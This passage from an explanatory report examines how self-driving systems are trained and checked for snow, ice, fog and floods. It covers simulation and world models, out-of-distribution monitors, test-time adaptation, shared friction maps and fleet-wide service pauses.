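Adding artificial snow to camera images doesn't teach a driving system how a car handles on a slippery road. To train for that, a developer can vary the simulator's physics between runs, a method called domain randomisation. One run might use a friction coefficient of 0.8, as on dry asphalt, and another 0.1, as on ice. The controller then can't rely on a single braking distance, and it may learn to estimate grip from how the car responds.

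A controller that can't estimate the grip has to assume the worst case. On a level road with a friction coefficient of 0.05, a car can stop within 50 metres only if it is going no faster than about 25 km/h. With a coefficient of 0.8, it could stop in the same distance from about 100 km/h. Training such a controller on very slippery roads could therefore make it drive far too slowly on dry ones, but leaving those roads out could make it unsafe on ice.

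Oh and Park's work on different vehicles suggests that training on varied physics can help, since their model handled unfamiliar simulated cars better. But it received each car's measurements directly, whereas a controller on a real road would have to estimate grip from its sensors and the car's movement.

### World models

A world model is a learned simulator that generates how a scene would unfold, including what the car's sensors would record. Engineers don't have to build every street and snowbank by hand, because the model has learned from video what they usually look like.

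Waymo introduced its version, based on Genie 3, in *The Waymo World Model* (2026). Genie 3 is Google DeepMind's general world model, trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. An engineer can change the weather with a written instruction, rearrange the road and traffic, or give the car different driving commands. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video, such as Waymo's example from Norway, into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would record.

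The broad training partly makes up for the shortage of snow in fleet data, since other people have filmed plenty of it. It also allows unusual combinations, such as Waymo's simulated scene of a tropical street with palm trees, covered in snow. Such scenes could stop a controller from learning that snow appears only with certain kinds of trees or buildings.

Another example from the February announcement is a flooded suburban cul-de-sac. Two months later, a Waymo car in San Antonio slowed for a flooded road and then drove into it. Being able to simulate a flood didn't ensure that the cars would stop for one. Engineers also have to choose relevant scenes, such as water of uncertain depth on a 40 mph road, and decide what the car should do in them.

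In August, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) mentioned tens of billions of simulated miles, roughly the number that the rule of three requires for deaths in snow. But simulated miles can't simply replace real ones in that calculation. If the simulated snow has too much grip, a billion miles on it would give a precise but inaccurate crash rate for real snow.

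Waymo adds that the surrounding traffic in a simulation has to react to its car. In a replay of recorded traffic, a car behind continues as recorded even if Waymo's car brakes, so the replay may include a collision that a real driver would have avoided.

Wayve released its own world model, GAIA-3, in December 2025. EVMagz reports that it has 15 billion parameters, about twice as many as its predecessor, and was trained on roughly ten times as much data. Wayve says the number of synthetic tests it has to reject has fallen about fivefold, and that early internal tests match real driving more closely. The report doesn't give the original rejection rate, but if it was 50 per cent, 10 per cent of the tests would still be unusable.

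NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025) reports that data from its world models improved both perception and driving models, especially in difficult scenarios. Waymo's February announcement gives no measurement of how closely its simulated snow matches real snow or how much training in it improves its cars' driving.

### Could the simulated snow be wrong?

The main objection to using simulation this way is that a simulator needs data too. If its developer has few recordings of snow, the simulated snow may be wrong, and the controller will learn the simulator's mistakes. How serious this is depends on which part of the simulation is wrong.

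The way bad weather looks on camera is the least worrying part to simulate, because a model can learn it from ordinary video. Mistakes still matter, since two artificial snow effects gave very different results in the Volkswagen tests. Lidar is harder to simulate because ordinary video doesn't record laser pulses bouncing off snowflakes, so Waymo has to transfer what its model learned from video to its own lidar. The February announcement describes camera and lidar output but doesn't mention radar, which worked best for detecting cars in fog and heavy snow in the K-Radar tests. A simulation without realistic radar can't test how well a car would use that sensor in a blizzard.

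Tyre grip is a more serious problem, because video doesn't directly record it and most videos show cars that stay under control. Waymo says its world model can follow specific driving inputs, which is useful for asking what would have happened if the car had braked earlier. But on ice a car may not follow its inputs, so something else has to calculate where it slides before the world model can generate the right view.

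A modest error in a simulator's estimate of grip can hide a crash, and running more simulations won't reveal the error. Suppose the simulator uses a friction coefficient of 0.3 for snow that really has 0.2. Braking from 50 km/h on a level road, the simulated car stops in 33 metres, but a real one needs 49. If an obstacle is 40 metres away when braking begins, the simulated car stops safely, while the real one hits the obstacle at about 22 km/h.

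Other drivers' behaviour may be the hardest part to simulate, because people drive differently in snow and sometimes slide through junctions. Liu and Feng warn that errors in simulated behaviour can make a car seem safer or more dangerous than it is. Suppose drivers slide past a red light in 1 of every 1,000 approaches on ice, but a simulator based on dry-road traffic makes this happen in 1 of 100,000. The simulator will underestimate the resulting crashes by a factor of about 100, and importance sampling would speed up the estimate without correcting it.

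### Checking the simulator

Developers can answer much of the objection without billions of snowy miles, because they can check parts of the simulator separately. They can fill some gaps in the recordings with known physics, such as Koschmieder's law and the braking formula, and then take the missing measurements on test tracks.

Twenty stops on different patches of snow would probably catch the error in the braking example. If individual stopping distances have a standard deviation of 10 metres, the average of 20 stops has a standard error of about 2 metres, far smaller than the 16-metre mistake. The developer would have to repeat the test for slush, ice and other surfaces, but that is much easier than waiting for enough crashes to measure their rate.

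| Part of the simulation | Source of real data | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images | Fleet recordings and dashcam videos | Does a detector make the same mistakes on real and simulated snow? |
| Lidar and radar | Recordings from the same sensors in snow | Are the false echoes and missing objects similar? |
| Tyre grip | Closed courses with snow and ice | Do the real and simulated cars stop and turn alike? |
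| Other drivers | Fleet recordings and crash records | Are the speeds, gaps, slides and near misses equally common? |

Checking the behaviour of other drivers takes more data, but it may still be feasible. Measuring to within 20 per cent how often drivers slide past red lights requires observing 96 slides, by the same calculation that gave 96 deaths. If drivers slide past on 1 in 1,000 icy approaches, that takes about 96,000 approaches. A hundred test cars that each observed 100 approaches a day would need about ten icy days, although those days should come from different storms and cities. For behaviour that occurs once in a million approaches, they would need about 10,000 icy days.

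Engineers can also use real logs to test the complete simulation. They can recreate the start of a recorded snowy drive, give the simulated car the same commands and compare its path with the real one. They should use storms that were not used to build the simulator, since otherwise it may only be reproducing the data it was built from. A good match is evidence that the simulator is accurate for similar drives, but weaker evidence for a steeper street or a different kind of ice.

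James (2025) gives Wayve's argument that test tracks can't capture the complexity of real roads. Simulation can supply that complexity, and Feng and colleagues' test of the Lincoln suggests a way to combine it with the real tyres and ice of a track. A real car on a frozen track could react to simulated traffic, so engineers could test a dangerous cut-in with real grip and without putting another driver at risk. Feng and colleagues' trials didn't cover ice, and the simulated drivers would need to behave as people do in winter.

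In DriveSafeSim, a project funded by the British government, Wayve and the University of Warwick are still studying whether regulators could rely on world models. Even a simulator that passes these checks covers only the conditions its developers have included. If nobody simulates water from a burst main freezing on a dry day, the first car to encounter that ice will have had no practice with it.

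## How can a car or a fleet tell that conditions are beyond it?

No simulator or training set will contain every kind of ice, so a car also needs to recognise when it can't handle a condition, early enough to slow down, stop or stay away. Recognising such a condition is often easier than driving well in it. For example, a person who has never driven in dense fog can still tell that they should leave the motorway.

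### Where to set the alarm

A warning system calculates a score, such as estimated visibility, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. A more sensitive threshold misses fewer hazards but gives more false alarms, which soon outnumber the correct ones when the hazard is rare.

Suppose conditions are beyond the car in 1 minute of driving out of 1,000, and a detector catches 95 per cent of those minutes but gives false alarms in 1 per cent of the others. Over 100,000 minutes, it catches 95 of the 100 bad minutes and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so more than nine alarms in ten are false. A car that pulled over at every alarm would stop needlessly about once every 100 minutes. A stricter threshold might cut the false alarms to 100 but catch only 70 of the 100 bad minutes.

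The right threshold depends on how the car would react. Let p be the probability that conditions are beyond the car, M the harm from carrying on when they are, and F the harm from reacting when they aren't. Reacting is worthwhile when pM > (1 − p)F, that is, when p > F/(F + M). If M is 1,000 times F, the car should react once p reaches about 0.1 per cent. Slowing down usually does much less harm than stopping in traffic, so a car should slow down on weaker evidence than it needs for a stop.

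### Visibility and blocked sensors

Software can estimate visibility from how quickly contrast fades with distance. Suppose a lane marking has a contrast of 0.6 with the road at 10 metres, and a similar marking has a contrast of 0.2 at 30 metres. Koschmieder's law then gives an extinction coefficient of ln(0.6/0.2)/20 = 0.055 per metre, and a visibility of about 71 metres. At 50 km/h, with a second to react, a car needs about 26 metres to stop on level dry asphalt, 63 on level snow and 113 on a snowy 10 per cent descent. This fog therefore calls for an alarm on the descent, where the car can't stop within the distance it can see, but not on level dry asphalt.

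The estimate fails if the road has no markings or snow covers them. Software can look for a blocked lens by checking for patches of the image that barely change while the car moves, but uniform fog can produce the same sign. Tesla's warning software, which has to detect such problems from the cameras alone, failed to detect ordinary glare and dust in crashes that US investigators reviewed.

Hodge and colleagues point out that a monitor also has to look for changes over different time spans, because some are sudden and others slow. Comparing each image with the previous one might catch a fog bank but miss slush that builds up on a lens over an hour.

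Cars have no suitable sensor for some hazards. After the Atlanta floods, Glen Chou of Georgia Tech said that cars typically struggle to estimate how deep a puddle is, according to WSB-TV's *Waymo pauses service in another state after Atlanta flooding issue* (2026).

### Grip from wheel slip

When a car accelerates, its driven wheels turn slightly faster than the car moves. Slip is the difference divided by the car's speed, so wheels turning at 10.2 metres a second on a car moving at 10 have a slip of 2 per cent. Slippery surfaces produce more slip for the same force.

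*Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* (2025) describes a simple method in which software compares the commanded speed with the speed measured by lidar and declares a slip when the gap exceeds a tuned threshold. The software then estimates the friction coefficient from the strongest acceleration recorded without a slip. The estimates agreed well with external measurements, but the tests covered only three surfaces and a few trials.

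This kind of estimate is less informative when the car is driven gently. If a car brakes at 1 metre per second squared without slipping, the friction coefficient must be at least about 0.1, which is consistent with almost anything from ice to dry asphalt. The car could brake harder as a test, but that is risky on ice with another car close behind.

### Disagreement between models

A developer can also train several planners on the same data, each from different starting weights, and compare their plans. On a clear road, their paths might end within 0.3 metres of one another, while in a snowstorm they might end up to 3 metres apart. An alarm that triggers when the paths end more than 1 metre apart would then separate the two cases, but this requires running several networks at once.

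The method fails when all the planners make the same mistake, which is a real danger because they learned from the same recordings. The four strongest models in *Fail2Drive* had different designs, yet all failed at the wall across the road, so agreement among them would have been weak evidence of safety.

### Scores for unfamiliar scenes

An out-of-distribution score measures how unusual an input is compared with the training data. One common method is to record the network's internal features for many training images, fit a probability distribution to them, and give a new image a high score if its features are improbable under that distribution.

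*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested how well such scores predict mistakes by LaneSegNet, a network that maps nearby lanes from camera images. It counted a frame as a failure if the mapped lanes were off by more than half a metre on average. AUROC is the probability that a monitor gives a random failed frame a higher score than a random good one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

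| Monitor | AUROC | Frames flagged | Mean error, flagged | Mean error, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual camera features | 0.679 | 29.1% | 0.60 m | 0.46 m |
| Unusual features in the top-down view | 0.729 | 15.9% | 0.66 m | 0.47 m |
| Internal features, trained on past failures | 0.780 | 32.3% | 0.64 m | 0.44 m |
| The finished lane map, trained on past failures | 0.825 | 33.2% | 0.65 m | 0.43 m |

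Unfamiliarity was a rather weak sign of failure. Monitors trained on examples of failure did better, but developers have no such examples for conditions the fleet has never met. Even the best monitor missed many failures. After it discarded the riskiest 20 per cent of frames, 33 per cent of the rest still failed, and after it discarded 40 per cent, 23 per cent did. No car could stop that often, although most half-metre errors in a lane map are probably harmless.

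Advani and colleagues also monitored the planner VAD, counting an average path error above 2 metres as a failure. A monitor that used the planner's internal features scored 0.868, while one that used only the car's motion, the navigation command and the planned path scored 0.924. Path errors tend to be larger at high speed and in turns, so the second monitor may partly detect difficult manoeuvres rather than strange conditions. No separate results for bad weather were reported for either test.

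A fleet's records of past failures can also help a more general monitor. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) describes a monitor that gives a vision-language model recent images and prompts it to reason about possible dangers. Adding descriptions of known failure types improved the monitor's F1 score. The researchers tested it on 200 familiar driving videos and 200 from a separate crash collection, where it held up better than classifiers trained on particular datasets.

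### When can a car learn to recognise the unfamiliar?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that no method can detect every kind of unfamiliar input. They call detection learnable if the error of an algorithm trained only on familiar data approaches the lowest achievable error as the training data grow, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data that the algorithm might face.

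Let α be the share of unfamiliar inputs. The overall error is (1 − α) times the error on familiar inputs plus α times the error on unfamiliar ones. For a single pair of distributions, detection is learnable exactly when

lowest overall error = (1 − α) × lowest familiar error + α × lowest unfamiliar error

for every α below 1. One rule therefore has to do as well on both kinds of input as the best separate rule does on each.

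Black ice violates this condition. Suppose wet roads are familiar, black ice isn't, and some images could show either. A rule that labels everything familiar makes no errors on wet roads, and a rule that labels everything unfamiliar makes none on ice, so the lowest possible error is zero in each case. But a single rule must give each shared image one label, which will be wrong either on wet roads or on ice. More recordings of wet roads wouldn't prevent these errors.

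Detection can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never look the same. The training data contain only familiar inputs, so they don't determine where the boundary should be. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the work, proves similar limits for ranking inputs, as measured by AUROC.

The results are more encouraging for conditions that look very different from the training data. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) showed in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection is learnable if every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance τ from every familiar one. The detector accepts anything within τ of a training example and raises an alarm for everything else. It never misses an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples cover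 more of the range of familiar inputs. Pooled recordings of ordinary driving could therefore reduce a fleet's false alarms, even if they contain no snow.

Nobody knows the value of τ for real roads, but it is close to zero for black ice in camera images. Adding temperature or wheel slip to the input could increase τ. Unfamiliarity is also an unreliable sign of danger, since snow on palm trees may be harmless and a flooded road can resemble the many wet roads in the training data.

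### Adapting on the move

A car could adjust its model to the new condition as it drives, instead of raising an alarm. Researchers call this test-time adaptation. Fang and colleagues, a different team from the theorists, tried it on the planners they had tested in artificial fog and snow.

After each image, the method slightly adjusts about 30,000 scaling values out of the 132 million parameters in UniAD's network. Because it has no correct answers to learn from, it uses two substitutes. One rewards the network for being more confident about what it detects. The other compares the position the planner predicted a moment earlier with the car's actual position. The method limits the size of each change and undoes it unless the position error falls.

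Across six planners, adaptation recovered an average of 58 per cent of the path accuracy lost in fog and 26 per cent of that lost in snow. It reversed less of the increase in collision rate, 23 per cent in fog and 20 per cent in snow. UniAD's collision rate in snow fell only slightly, to 0.84 per cent, which is about three times its rate in clear weather. The extra computing took an average of 20 milliseconds per image on a data-centre processor.

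When a network adapts, errors can build up from one change to the next. Without the limits and checks, SparseDrive's path error at one stage of the test was worse than with no adaptation. Large errors in the car's measured position and heading also removed adaptation's benefit for path accuracy. A network that has learned to be more confident may also be more confident when it is wrong, so an alarm that relies on its uncertainty could fail to go off.

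The main tests were also open-loop, so comparing positions gave the planner a hint about what the human driver did. A car that drives itself goes roughly where its planner sends it, so even a bad plan would pass the check. Fang and colleagues describe one closed-loop case in detail, in which the adapted planner avoided a collision. They also reset the network after each short scene, so the tests don't show how it would behave over a two-hour drive in snow. By the end of such a drive, the software would differ from the version that passed the developer's release tests.

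### Live reports from other cars

Pooled data can also give a car facts about the road ahead without improving its driving ability. A report of ice on a bridge can help a car whose sensors can't detect the ice, but only until it melts.

Volvo Cars ran a pilot with the Swedish and Norwegian road authorities in which cars sent friction data to a cloud service, which warned other vehicles near slippery patches, according to Just Auto. The test fleet later grew from about 50 cars to 1,000, according to Traffic Technology Today's *Scandinavian C-ITS project to test road-surface information sharing*.

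NIRA Dynamics, a Volkswagen subsidiary in Sweden, builds friction maps from a much larger fleet of around three million vehicles, according to Volkswagen Group's *Increasingly accurate maps for safe driving even on slippery roads*. Sweden's road authority buys data from both Volvo and NIRA for 7 million kronor (€635,000) a year. It gets 300 million measurements, compared with 3,000 from its old test vehicles, according to ETSC's *Sweden uses real-time car data to detect slippy roads* (2025). By comparison, Sweden has 790 weather stations for 100,000 kilometres of road, or one every 127 kilometres, according to DATEX II's *Digital Winter* (2023).

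Even 300 million measurements give sparse coverage of a whole road network. If that is a year's total and the cars covered every road equally, each kilometre would get about eight measurements a day, and the latest would typically be three hours old. In practice, the data are much fresher on motorways and much staler on quiet mountain roads.

Little independent evidence exists on how accurate these friction estimates are. *Learning to cooperatively estimate road surface friction* (2023) found only one public test of NIRA's estimates, a bachelor's thesis in which one car made 21 runs on snowy and icy roads. The error averaged 15 per cent across the runs, with a median of 11 per cent. On a snowy 10 per cent descent, an estimate 15 per cent too high would make the calculated braking distance from 50 km/h 23 metres too short. Grip also depends on the tyres, so a reading from a car with winter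 tyres may be too high for a car without them.

Aurora's *Assessment of Connected Vehicle Friction Measurement Data* (2024) is the fullest account of how the maps perform, and NIRA's own staff wrote it for a partnership of American highway agencies. The system divides roads into sections of 75 feet (23 metres) and updates them every ten minutes. The trial marked a stretch of road red if more than 10 per cent of the sections with data were slippery. The cut-off for "slippery" was a friction coefficient of 0.61, far above typical values for snow, so a stretch could be marked red when it was much less slippery than ice.

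Early in the trial, coverage fell when the roads became slippery, so a fleet that took missing reports to mean the roads were safe would have sent its cars onto the worst ones. NIRA had set up its software for markets dominated by two-wheel-drive cars, but almost all the cars in the trial regions had all-wheel drive, and a filter was discarding most of their low-friction readings. Correcting this quadrupled the coverage in slippery conditions.

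The staff also combined the last 60 minutes of readings to make the signal steadier. If traffic is even, ten icy minutes supply a sixth of those readings, enough to turn the signal red almost at once. The signal can then stay red for most of an hour after a lorry has gritted the road. That delay is safer than clearing the warning too early, but no warning appears until a suitable car crosses the ice.

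On Interstate 80 in Utah, the signal once indicated slippery conditions several hours before the state lowered the speed limit. In a separate study, summarised in Aurora's report, LSM Analytics examined five storms and concluded that hourly data could support winter maintenance. It compared low readings with photographs of the road, which can confirm wintry conditions but not the size of the error in the readings. Iowa DOT's *Using Connected Vehicle Data to Enhance Winter Safety* (2024) warns that the data may not be worth their cost where there are too few connected cars.

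Better processing may improve friction estimates. *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (2026) reports that estimating friction after a drive, from the whole recording, worked better than common methods that estimate it during the drive. These estimates come too late for the car that made the recording, but they can help the next one. For now, hourly signals over long stretches of road are better suited to deciding whether to send cars out than to choosing a speed for the next bend.

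### What the fleet does with a warning

A company can respond to a warning by limiting speeds, closing some roads to its cars, ordering them to stop or pausing the whole service. Waymo uses forecasts, official alerts and live weather data to make such decisions, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Waymo told AccuWeather that it may pause service during intense rain or when flash floods are possible, and that it was limiting access to areas that might flood.

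These rules work only if they take effect before the hazard. In the Atlanta flood in May, Waymo's internal triggers and the official alerts both came too late, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. Blocked drains, which are hard to predict from a rain forecast, had made the flooding worse.

Closing one type of road to driverless cars is cruder but doesn't need a forecast. The Los Angeles Times reported that in November 2026 California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after incidents involving emergency vehicles and roadworks, and that the company then suspended freeway driving in every state.

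A car's usual last resort is a minimal-risk stop, which means halting in the safest place it can reach. In bad weather, nowhere within reach may be safe. If the car stops in its lane in fog with 50 metres of visibility, a driver approaching from behind at 80 km/h, with a second to react, needs about 54 metres to stop even on dry asphalt. In a flood, pulling over to the kerb may put the car in deeper water than stopping in the middle of the road.

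### When the whole fleet stops

Stopped cars are a much bigger problem when many stop together. Suppose each of 100 cars has a 1 per cent chance of stalling in a storm. If the cars stall independently, the chance that ten or more stall in the same storm is below one in ten million. If a shared weakness makes them all stall in one storm out of 100, the average is still one stalled car per storm, but eventually all 100 will block the streets at once.

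Cars in a fleet have already failed together without a storm. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark and some Waymo cars stopped in the middle of junctions, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. The following spring, at least a hundred Baidu robotaxis halted abruptly in traffic in a Chinese city, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). Human drivers can fail together too, as when the Atlanta storm submerged several ordinary cars. But drivers differ in caution and local knowledge, so some will turn back where others drive in.

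Central control also gives a fleet an advantage, because one decision can keep every car off the road, though the timing matters. Waymo's first November pause in San Francisco came after its cars had begun blocking flooded streets, but its second came before the storm, partly to keep roads clear for emergency crews. If the storm turns out to be mild, an early pause stops rides unnecessarily, and this will matter more as more people come to depend on robotaxis in bad weather.
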